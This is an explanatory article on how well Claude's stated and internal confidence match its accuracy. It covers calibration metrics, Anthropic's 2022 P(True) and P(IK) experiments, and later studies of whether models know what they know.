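# Calibration of Claude's internal and stated confidence

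## What calibration means and how it is measured

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, often indicates how confident it is in an answer, with a percentage if the user asked for one or with a word such as "probably". A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence are right, as are 60% of those to which it gives 60%.

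"I'm 90% sure" is a claim about how often such answers are right, so no single answer can test it. A calibrated model gets a tenth of its 90% answers wrong, so one wrong answer is almost no evidence against it. The answers used to test it also have to be to questions like the reader's own. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to attach calibrated percentages to its maths answers. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Someone who judged the model's confidence by its results on the easier problems would have trusted it far too much on the harder ones.

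"Probably" is harder to interpret than a percentage because somebody first has to decide what number it stands for. Researchers assign values to phrases by hand or have a second model judge the reply in context; *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "I am not very sure" becoming 0.3. Ordinary readers rely on intuition, which may be wrong. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models rank probability words in much the same order as people do, but without people's calibration. A reader can fairly take "probably" to mean less confidence than "almost certainly", but can't tell how much less from the word alone.

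### Three things called confidence

"Confidence" can refer to three different quantities, which *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) measures separately. Internal confidence is how sure the model is, as judged from the probabilities it computes while writing, its activations (the numbers passing through the network), or how often it repeats an answer when asked again, rather than from what it says about itself. Stated confidence is a percentage or probability in the reply. The third quantity is the confidence implied by the wording, through hedges like "might" and "possibly" or their absence.

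Claude's internal confidence, stated confidence and accuracy can all differ. In a hypothetical example, Claude is asked in 100 separate conversations what year an obscure composer died. It answers 1741 in 60 of them and gives various other years in the rest, so its internal confidence in 1741 is about 60%. When the user asks for a percentage, Claude replies "1741, 90% sure". When the user asks only for the year, it replies "He died in 1741", which most people would take as close to certain. If Claude's 90% answers to similar questions are right 70% of the time, its accuracy matches none of these three confidence levels.

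A model's stated confidence doesn't have to match its internal confidence. The model generates a stated percentage the same way it generates the rest of its answer. The percentage may draw on any internal signal that exists, or it may just be a number that tends to follow an answer. Wang and colleagues sampled stated percentages from three small open models and found that fewer than 5% were below 50%. The percentages clustered at the high end of the scale, even for wrong answers.

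### Scoring twenty answers

Suppose Claude answers twenty questions. It gives ten answers 90% confidence, and seven of those are right. It gives the other ten 60%, and six are right. Accuracy is 13 out of 20, or 65%, and average confidence is 75%.

The simplest measure is overconfidence:

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy = 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10

A negative result would mean underconfidence. This measure can miss miscalibration because opposite errors cancel. If eight of the 60% answers had been right, accuracy would have been 75% and overconfidence zero, even though the model would have been 20 points overconfident in one group and 20 points underconfident in the other.

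Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by taking the size of the gap in each group before averaging:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

Here that comes to ½ × |0.7 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10. When confidence takes many values, the result depends on how the researchers group them, because errors within a group can still cancel. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's early study of self-evaluation, used ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, while other researchers divided the confidence scale into equal bands. Small samples also add noise. A perfectly calibrated model would get seven or fewer right out of ten answers given with 90% confidence about 7% of the time, so a test needs many more than twenty questions.

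The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome z, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − z)²

A right answer at 90% scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 60% the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 4.90, and dividing by twenty gives 0.245. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores exactly 0.25. Because the errors are squared, if an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term reflects uncertainty about the answer, and changing c can't reduce it. The second is zero only when c equals p, so overstating and understating confidence both raise the expected score.

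Researchers use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which the measures above do not show. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

AUROC = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) ÷ all pairs

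Pairing each of the 13 right answers with each of the 7 wrong ones makes 91 pairs. In 28 pairs, Claude gave the right answer 90% confidence and the wrong one 60%. In 18, the wrong answer had the higher confidence, and the other 45 were ties. Counting each tie as half gives a score of (28 + 22.5) ÷ 91, or about 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude's confidence in this example is of very little help in deciding which answers to double-check.

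If the model instead states 65% confidence for every answer, the ECE falls to zero, because thirteen of the twenty answers are right and confidence equals accuracy. But every pair is now tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The table compares this labelling with the original and two others for the same twenty answers.

| Confidence given | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to ten answers, 60% to ten | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
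| 65% to all twenty | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 70% to the first ten, 60% to the other ten | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 99% to every right answer, 98% to every wrong one | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.336 | 1.00 |

(The ECE in the last row treats 99% and 98% as separate groups.)

The constant 65% has a better Brier score than the original labels. The original labels contained some information about which answers were right, which improved their score by 0.0025, but their exaggeration worsened it by 0.02. The percentages in the bottom row are very poorly calibrated, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could use them to separate right answers from wrong ones without error. A model can therefore have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and a high AUROC even if its percentages don't match how often it is right.

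Wang and colleagues found something close to the constant-65% case when they trained Qwen3-8B with a method that rewards correct answers and subtracts a Brier penalty for the model's stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly changed how often it stated each of a few common percentages, until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

### Where the probabilities come from

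A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and these probabilities are the most direct form of internal confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of "B" is the model's confidence in option B. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because equivalent answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington" split the probability between them, and an answer of several tokens has a separate probability for each one. If a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, multiplying them gives 0.36, while the geometric mean, a length-adjusted average that many researchers prefer, gives 0.6.

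Choices like that one can change which type of confidence score ranks best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that disagree over whether stated percentages, token probabilities or agreement among repeated answers are best. It also finds that changing the method of measurement can reverse the ranking of stated and token confidence, even when the answers stay the same.

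Token probabilities first come from a base model, a network trained to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This training, called pretraining, gives some reason to hope for calibration, because a model that puts 90% on words that appear 70% of the time predicts worse than one that puts 70% on them. But a base model makes a poor assistant, because it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

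Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train Claude, people rank alternative replies, and the training pushes the model towards replies like those they ranked higher. People rank the replies by preference, without checking that probabilities match frequencies, so an assistant built on a well-calibrated base model may not be well calibrated.

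Temperature is a setting that adjusts the token probabilities. The model first produces a raw score for each candidate token, and the software divides those scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, as the programming tutorial site Real Python explains. On a question with two options, a temperature of 2 flattens a 90/10 split to 75/25, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens it to about 99/1. The same option stays more likely in both cases. People usually change the temperature to get more or less varied text, but researchers also use it to correct miscalibration. If the twenty questions above had two options each, a temperature of about 2.6 would lower the confidence of the 90% answers to 70%, their true accuracy. It would also lower the 60% answers to 54%, leaving an ECE of about 0.03 and the AUROC unchanged. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that a correction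 of this kind, applied to confidence scores taken from the hedges of OpenAI's GPT-4o, reduced the average ECE over three question sets from 0.131 to 0.036.

### What an outsider can measure

Most people who test Claude use Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs send requests to the model, and it does not appear to return token probabilities. OpenAI's API has a field for them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to running OpenAI-style code on Claude, lists requests for this field as ignored and the field as always empty in responses. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list dozens of changes between late September and 9 November, but no token-probability feature.

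Workarounds are harder with newer models. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature setting. The API also returns an error if they try to write the opening words of Claude's reply, which would have been one way to force a bare answer. The model's reasoning step is always on, though the model decides how much to use it.

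Evidence from Claude's token probabilities or activations has to come from Anthropic or from people to whom Anthropic gives access. Other testers can ask Claude for a percentage, study its wording, or ask the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. Counting is the closest substitute for measuring internal confidence, but it is rough. If Claude would give a certain answer 60% of the time, twenty repeats estimate that share with a standard error of 11 percentage points, and a hundred repeats with a standard error of 5. Agreement between repeats is also not the same measure as the probability of a token, because Claude may reason through the question again each time.

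*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, lists calibration as a component of honesty. Claude should try to have calibrated uncertainty, admit when it doesn't know, and avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". This last requirement is about whether Claude's stated confidence matches its internal confidence, whereas most tests measure whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If Claude's internal confidence in an answer is 60% and it says 60%, it meets the requirement even if only 40% of such answers are correct. If it says 90% instead, it falls short even if 90% of them are correct.

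## Anthropic's 2022 experiments: judging an answer already given

In their July 2022 experiments on judging answers, Kadavath and colleagues used four base models, which had only learned to predict text. The models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network). The researchers also briefly tested RLHF models, but not the Claude assistants that Anthropic later sold. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence of what pretraining can produce, and they apply to Claude only to the extent that post-training preserves it.

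The researchers wanted to know whether a model can judge if an answer it has just given is right. They started with an easier task, in which the model had to pick the right answer from a list.

### Lettered options

A question in their preferred format looks like this:

```
Question: Which planet has the most mass?
Choices:
 (A) Mars
 (B) Jupiter
 (C) Venus
Answer:
```

The text stops at "Answer:", so the model should continue with a letter, and the researchers read the probability of each one.

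The model sees the options first and answers with a short label, so this format avoids the problems that equivalent wordings and multi-token answers cause on open questions. BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, normally lists its options without letters and has the model write out its choice in full, and calibration was poorer in that format.

With lettered options, the largest model's probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct on BIG-Bench as a whole. Calibration was also good on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were difficult for these models, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A model can be calibrated on questions it often gets wrong if it spreads its probability over the options instead of concentrating it on one. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, the researchers saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration.

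Larger models were better calibrated in almost every case. Calibration was usually good with no examples in the prompt, but it improved when five solved questions came before the new one. Those examples came from the same test, so they showed the model what kind of question to expect. The model doesn't have that information when a user asks a question without giving examples.

### "None of the above"

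A model choosing from a list only has to decide which option looks best next to the others, so it can be confident in B because A and C are absurd. To find out whether the models could judge each option separately, the researchers replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". This became the right answer if the option it replaced had been right.

When "none of the above" was an option, accuracy fell sharply on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, and calibration became much worse. Even the largest model gave "none of the above" too little probability, and neither five nor twenty solved examples fixed this. So 80% on option B in the ordinary format is closer to "80% if one of these options is right" than to an unconditional 80%.

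One possible objection is that some questions stop making sense after the change. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about stages of development before birth. With "a fetus" removed from the list, "an embryo" looks like the next best answer. Kadavath and colleagues thought the change made sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions, but Tam and colleagues found it suitable for only about half to three quarters, depending on the field. They repeated the test on suitable questions with 28 models.

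The effect persisted, with average accuracy at 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option, and 35.0% when it replaced the right one. In that last case, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 88.0% to 38.4%, and Claude 3 Haiku from 80.2% to 20.6%, the largest fall of any model in the test. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 89.2% to 48.7%, but its confidence, measured as the average probability it gave the letter it chose, dropped by only about 3 percentage points in a separate run that asked for immediate answers. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports the same pattern for six models answering questions about videos.

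Reasoning before answering seems to help. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 68 medical questions before and after changing the options so that "none of the other answers" was correct, which a clinician confirmed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60 correctly before the change and 42 after. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length, went from 63 to 57. Tam and colleagues also saw smaller losses in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer before checking it against the options.

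The problem persists in newer models, and at least one also makes the opposite mistake. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other models on problems such as pairing people up according to their preferences. The models rarely chose "none of the above", even when every listed solution was invalid. But on questions about incomplete rankings, when "not enough information" was offered as an option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it even when the rankings settled the answer.

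### From true-or-false questions to P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues next showed the model a question with one proposed answer, instead of a list of options, and asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. They took the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer from each multiple-choice question, so half the proposed answers were right. The largest model was well calibrated on BIG-Bench in this format too, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%.

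P(True) comes from asking the same thing about an answer the model produced itself:

1. The model answers an open question, with the temperature set to 1 so that its probabilities are unadjusted.
2. The researchers put the question and the answer into a new prompt, and ask whether the answer is true or false.
3. They read the probability of "(A)", the label for "True".
4. They check the answer and compare the result with that probability.

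Because some probability can go to tokens other than the two labels, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, rescale it:

P(True) = p(A) ÷ (p(A) + p(B))

If the model puts 0.54 on A and 0.36 on B, P(True) is 0.60.

The 2022 study tried this on trivia, arithmetic, filling in a missing word in a passage, school mathematics problems with written working (GSM8k), and short Python programs (HumanEval). Without examples from the task in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. The researchers call this condition "zero-shot", although the prompt contained six examples they had written themselves, covering arithmetic, trivia and filling in blanks.

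Even so, the largest model's right answers tended to receive a higher P(True) than its wrong ones. Putting twenty examples from the same task in the prompt improved calibration more than it improved AUROC. The examples seem to have rescaled the percentages more than they changed which answers ranked highest.

Some of the good scores don't show that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. The smaller models got almost every programming problem wrong, and a model that is right 2% of the time can earn an excellent Brier score of 0.02 by giving every answer a P(True) of zero.

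### Showing the model its other answers

P(True) improved when the model could see other answers it might have given. The researchers sampled five answers to each question, listed all five in the prompt as brainstormed ideas, and then asked about one of them. For instance, a model might answer 1741 three times when asked when an obscure composer died, and 1738 and 1745 once each. If the model is then asked about 1738, the full list shows that 1741 came up more often, which a prompt containing only 1738 would not show.

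This helped on all the short-answer tasks, but less on code and GSM8k, probably because two correct programs can look quite different, so a list of five has no clear favourite. Combining the five answers with twenty examples from the task gave the best Brier score on every task. For picking out correct answers, though, the researchers' own six-example prompt seemed to work better than the twenty examples on code and GSM8k. They thought this might be because of the length of the answers.

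### Keeping only the answers above 0.5

The researchers also measured how useful P(True) would be as a filter. They compared a model's accuracy on all its answers with its accuracy on those where P(True) was above 0.5. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, and P(True) is above 0.5 for 32 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Accuracy is then 40% overall and 64% (32 of 50) among the answers that pass. This comparison doesn't count the eight right answers that the filter discards. It also doesn't test calibration, since answers with a P(True) of 0.51 and 0.99 both pass.

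The answers that passed were correct substantially more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that the models' ability to check answers was improving faster than their ability to produce them.

The growing difference is weak evidence on its own that larger models are better at checking answers. In the invented example, the filter passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. For a model that gets only 5 questions in 100 right, an equally good filter raises accuracy from 5% to about 12%, a gain of 7 points instead of 24. So the gain can grow as a model gets better at answering, even if it gets no better at checking. A further experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers had models of each size judge answers written by models of every size, and the larger models were better judges. Every judge saw the same answers,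 so a difference in how many were right can't explain this.

### P(True) on newer models

Three studies from 2026 tried versions of P(True) on newer models, none of them Claude, and had mixed results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested five small open models on multiple-choice questions. Kapikiran and colleagues used open-ended questions and five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) used questions about data in tables and followed the original method more loosely. The model answered, was asked in a second turn whether its answer was correct, and gave its own estimate of the probability that it was.

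The table shows some of the best and worst results, as AUROC scores, next to a rival signal from the same study.

| Study | Model | Questions | P(True) | Rival signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalod | Qwen-7B | ARC-Challenge (reasoning and knowledge) | 0.89 | 0.56 (token probability) |
| Phalod | Qwen-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.59 (token probability) |
| Phalod | TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.36 | 0.56 (token probability) |
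| Kapikiran and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 0.71 | 0.53 (token probability) |
| Kapikiran and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | MedMCQA (medical exams) | 0.50 | 0.74 (token probability) |
| Voss | Llama-3.3-70B | TableBench | 0.62 | 0.85 (agreement among five answers) |
| Voss | Gemini 2.5 Flash | TableBench | 0.42 | 0.81 (agreement among five answers) |

P(True) can separate right answers from wrong ones much better than the token probabilities of the original answer, or no better than chance. In two of these rows its AUROC is below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. The wording of the true-or-false question also affects the result. When Phalod rephrased it as an audit of the answer, the AUROC of Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA rose from 0.55 to 0.62.

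Kapikiran and colleagues found no benefit from size. GPT-4.1 was about twice as accurate as Ministral 3 on medical questions, but P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well for both. This doesn't flatly contradict the 2022 result, because the four Anthropic models shared a design and a training method, whereas these five came from different developers. Each model also judged its own answers, and a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Kapikiran and colleagues also asked the models whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", not just whether it was true.

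In the same study, researchers gave the models several of their own answers to choose from, added "none of the above" to the list, and treated a high probability on that option as a sign of doubt. For the largest and smallest models, this improved AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons. A model may give the option more probability when its answers are wrong, but still too little to choose it.

### Does the model know what it knows?

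Kadavath and colleagues argued that a model able to give calibrated answers about whether it knows something "must know something about what it knows". That is reasonable if it means only that the network contains information about which answers are likely to be right. Without that information, it would be hard to explain how even the poorly calibrated version of P(True) separated right from wrong answers on the largest model.

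P(True) is the probability a model gives that a proposed answer is correct. Anyone could have written that answer, so P(True) doesn't establish that the model is examining itself. The researchers point out that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own text from someone else's. If a model had special access to its own reliability, its own answers might be the easiest for it to judge, but when models judged one another's answers, those from smaller models were always easier. The researchers suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its borderline between true and false, or that it may be overconfident about them. To test self-knowledge more directly, they trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it.

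Calibration also depended on the question format. The same model was well calibrated with lettered options, badly calibrated when "none of the above" was an option, and well calibrated again when asked about one answer at a time. Users' ordinary questions have none of these formats. The experiments show that a suitable prompt can elicit a calibrated probability from the model, but they don't show that its ordinary answers reflect that probability.

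The researchers acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate the truth from what people say. A base model learns by imitating human writing, so a high P(True) could mean that an answer is correct or that people would call it correct. On most trivia questions, the two coincide. TruthfulQA partly tests the difference because its questions target popular errors, and the largest 2022 model was well calibrated on it when shown the answer options. But people also wrote its correct answers, so the test can't show what a model would do if it had good evidence for something people had not yet worked out.

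## Anthropic's 2022 experiments: predicting whether the model knows

P(IK) is the probability a model gives, after reading a question and before proposing an answer, that it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues had to train the models to produce P(IK), whereas they could obtain P(True) by prompting alone because it concerns an answer the model has already been given.

### How the training worked

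The researchers first had to find out which questions each model could answer:

1. The model answers a question from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, 30 times at a temperature of 1. Ten solved questions in the prompt keep its answers in a format that a program can check.
2. The program compares each answer with the accepted ones.
3. The question enters the training data 30 times, labelled "I know" once for each right answer and "I don't know" once for each wrong one. If 20 answers were right, the data contain 20 "I know" copies and 10 "I don't know" copies.
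4. The model learns to predict the label from the question.

To make the prediction, the researchers gave the model an extra output, called a value head, which produces a single probability instead of one for every possible next token. The head produces this probability at every token, but they trained and read it only at the last token of the question, when the model has processed all of it. The training adjusted the whole model along with the head.

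Giving the same question contradictory labels has a purpose. Training penalises the model for putting a low probability on the label it is shown, and if p is the probability of "I know", the total penalty for the 30 copies is:

penalty = −20 × ln(p) − 10 × ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p is 20/30, or about 67%, so the training pushes P(IK) towards the share of answers the model gets right. That is a loose sense of "know". Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, gave the team the example of asking for a composite (non-prime) whole number between 1 and 100, which a model picking numbers at random would get right about 75% of the time.

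The researchers also tried a plain-language version, in which the model learned to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They hoped that a few solved examples in the prompt would help this version a great deal on unfamiliar kinds of question, but early experiments showed no major gains. They kept the value head, which also let them read P(IK) at any point in a text, though they thought the plain-language version was worth trying again. The findings below therefore concern a number read from inside the network and don't show that the model could have stated it in a reply.

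### From trivia to other tasks

The 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on trivia questions the model had not seen in training. Its AUROC, which measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model gets right more than half the time from the rest, was 0.864. The smallest models were less well calibrated.

The researchers then tested the trivia-trained model on other tasks, including LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. They also trained a version on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and writing Python functions together. They did not train either version on the GSM8k word problems.

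| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Arithmetic is the clearest example of ranking transferring without calibration. The trivia-trained model was better at separating sums it could do from those it couldn't than at separating trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic than on trivia. Its P(IK) was mostly too low on unfamiliar tasks.

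A model that has learned to give lower scores to harder-looking questions may well do the same with arithmetic problems, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. But the model learned which percentage to give each level of difficulty from its success rate on trivia, and that training included no data on how often it gets arithmetic right.

The ranking was also poor on LAMBADA. The trivia-trained model gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get.

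Training on all four tasks fixed most of this, but three of the large improvements are on tasks the model had now been trained on. GSM8k is the only test of transfer for the four-task version. AUROC there rose from 0.624 to 0.752, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The Brier scores for GSM8k also look better than they should, because the model failed most of the problems.

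When the researchers trained models of each size on trivia alone, the larger models' predictions generally transferred better to arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python, as measured by AUROC.

### Articles and hints

P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant information, although the training questions had come without reference material. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find.

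A model could get the same result by treating any extra text as helpful. The researchers tested for this on GSM8k, using three kinds of hint:

- **Good hints** were parts of a correct worked solution. P(IK) generally rose as the researchers revealed more of the solution.
- **Bad hints** were the model's own worked solutions that had ended in a wrong answer. P(IK) was lower than with good hints, but the bad hints still partly fooled the model.
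- **Irrelevant hints** were solutions to other problems. They lowered P(IK).

So P(IK) depended on what the extra text contained. The bad hints were a harder test than the irrelevant ones because they contained mistakes that the model itself had made and might make again. The version trained on four tasks responded more consistently to partial hints than the version trained on trivia.

### Does P(IK) measure the model or the question?

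All of these results could come from a model that has learned how hard questions are in general. An obscure rodeo question is hard for almost anyone, and easier with a relevant article. A model that estimated general difficulty could achieve a high AUROC, and good calibration on familiar tasks, without any information about itself. Kadavath and colleagues raised this objection and ran two experiments to test it.

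The researchers used two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture. One was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality body of text, and the other on a single copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. After training each model to predict its own results on trivia, the researchers looked at the test questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

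| Test questions | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions that it alone got right, by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. If the scores reflected only the same general difficulty, both models should have given higher scores to the same set of questions. One set may have been somewhat harder overall, but that would widen one gap and narrow the other, so it can't explain an average gap of about six points. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because each gap would have a standard error of only about 2.6 points even if the scores were spread as widely as possible.

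The experiment is therefore decent evidence that P(IK) contained some information about the particular model, at least for this pair, but also evidence that it didn't contain much. If the individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, a six-point gap would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.57 on these questions, whereas both models scored above 0.86 on trivia as a whole. Even a perfect predictor might not do very well here, because a model probably gets many of these questions right on some attempts and wrong on others. But a user would gain very little by relying on P(IK) to choose which of the two models to ask.

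The gap also doesn't show that a model was using its own memory. Each had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers, so A might have learned that A does well on sport and badly on opera, which an outsider could learn from the same record. In their second experiment, the researchers trained both models on both records. The table gives the AUROC of each combination.

| Model making the predictions | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
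|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

B predicted its own results better than A did, but A had no advantage in predicting A's. Kadavath and colleagues called this "mixed but encouraging", and found much the same when they looked only at questions on which the models differed. The four numbers would fit if each model had an advantage of about 0.013 in predicting its own results and B were also better at prediction in general by about the same amount. The two effects would cancel for A's results and add up for B's. The numbers would also fit if neither model had any self-knowledge and B were somewhat lucky. A single pair of models can't separate the two explanations.

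### Can models predict themselves better than other models can?

Later researchers have turned the swapped-training experiment into a general test of "privileged access", meaning information about a model that the model can use but an outsider can't. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that, after training, a model predicted its own responses to hypothetical prompts better than a second model trained on the same record of the first model's behaviour. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that this shows privileged access, but point out that the model may be running through the task internally and reporting the result. That would still be useful for P(IK), because silently trying to recall an answer is a good way to find out whether one knows it, but it wouldn't require the model to represent its own state of knowledge.

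The advantage is smaller or absent when models predict correctness. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the swapped-training experiment on MMLU exam questions with two openly available models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Shown only the question, the two models were about equally good at predicting Llama's results, and also at predicting Qwen's. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, similarly found that when a model states its confidence, its estimate of difficulty is about as informative about another model's performance as about its own.

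These comparisons could miss a small amount of self-knowledge, because models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On those questions, a correct prediction about one model is also correct about the other. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict a model's correctness from its own activations or from another model's, and scored them only on questions that just one of the two models got right.

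On factual questions, the model's own activations now gave better predictions than the best alternative. On TriviaQA, which Anthropic had also used, the advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC for four open models, averaged over the layers of the network. There was no advantage on mathematics. This makes sense if the private information comes from trying to retrieve a memory, because whether a model has stored an obscure fact depends on its training data, while the difficulty of a math problem depends mostly on the problem itself. The result fits the 2022 experiments, which also used trivia and found a small effect.

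Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Ashuach and colleagues tested Claude. The studies that included Claude had to rely on what it wrote or chose, and most addressed slightly different questions.

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) came closest to testing P(IK) on Claude. The study covered 17 models, including five Claude models from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. For each question, the model could answer or pass it to a teammate, and its goal was to maximise the team's score. A model that can tell which questions it can answer should keep those questions. Ackerman measured how well these choices correlated with the model's earlier results on the same questions, after adjusting for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Many models showed some self-knowledge, and newer ones tended to show more, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3 for any model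 on any of the four question sets.

That figure could overstate or understate the models' self-knowledge. Adjusting for topic and length doesn't fully account for how hard a question is for models in general, so some of the correlation may still come from recognising hard questions. But some models tended not to pass questions on, even to a teammate with a perfect record, which would hide any self-knowledge they had.

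Models can also try to predict their accuracy on a whole subject, but at that level there is less about themselves to know. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, whose models included Claude Sonnet 5, estimated that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in accuracy between MMLU subjects was specific to a model. Even after seeing the exact test questions, models' forecasts of their own accuracy had an average correlation of only 0.43 with their results. The correlation was 0.62 for other models' forecasts about themselves and 0.83 for other models' actual accuracy. Because so little of the variation is specific to each model, the weak self-forecasts are little evidence about whether models have privileged access to what they know. They do show that similar models' results are a better guide to where a model will struggle than its own forecast.

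Claude did show a small advantage over other models in explaining its own decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other models predict how a model would decide a slightly altered case, such as whether a patient with a different age had heart disease. Explanations from Claude 4.5 models removed 30.2% of the errors in predicting their decisions, compared with 28.0% for explanations from outside models that had reached the same decision. But a model could explain its decisions accurately without knowing whether they are correct.

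The most recent Claude models in these tests are Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked them and 31 other models to predict their accuracy on different types of visual task, such as counting objects or reading charts. Sonnet 5.5's predictions were on average 18 percentage points too low. Haiku 5.5's predictions correctly identified the harder of two tasks 85% of the time, in a score that gives more weight to large differences. Ranking the tasks by other models' average accuracy was right 70% of the time, and Haiku 5.5 was the only commercial model in the study to beat that. But when asked directly which of two tasks it would do better on, Haiku 5.5 was right only 49% of the time, so its apparent self-knowledge depended on how the researchers asked.

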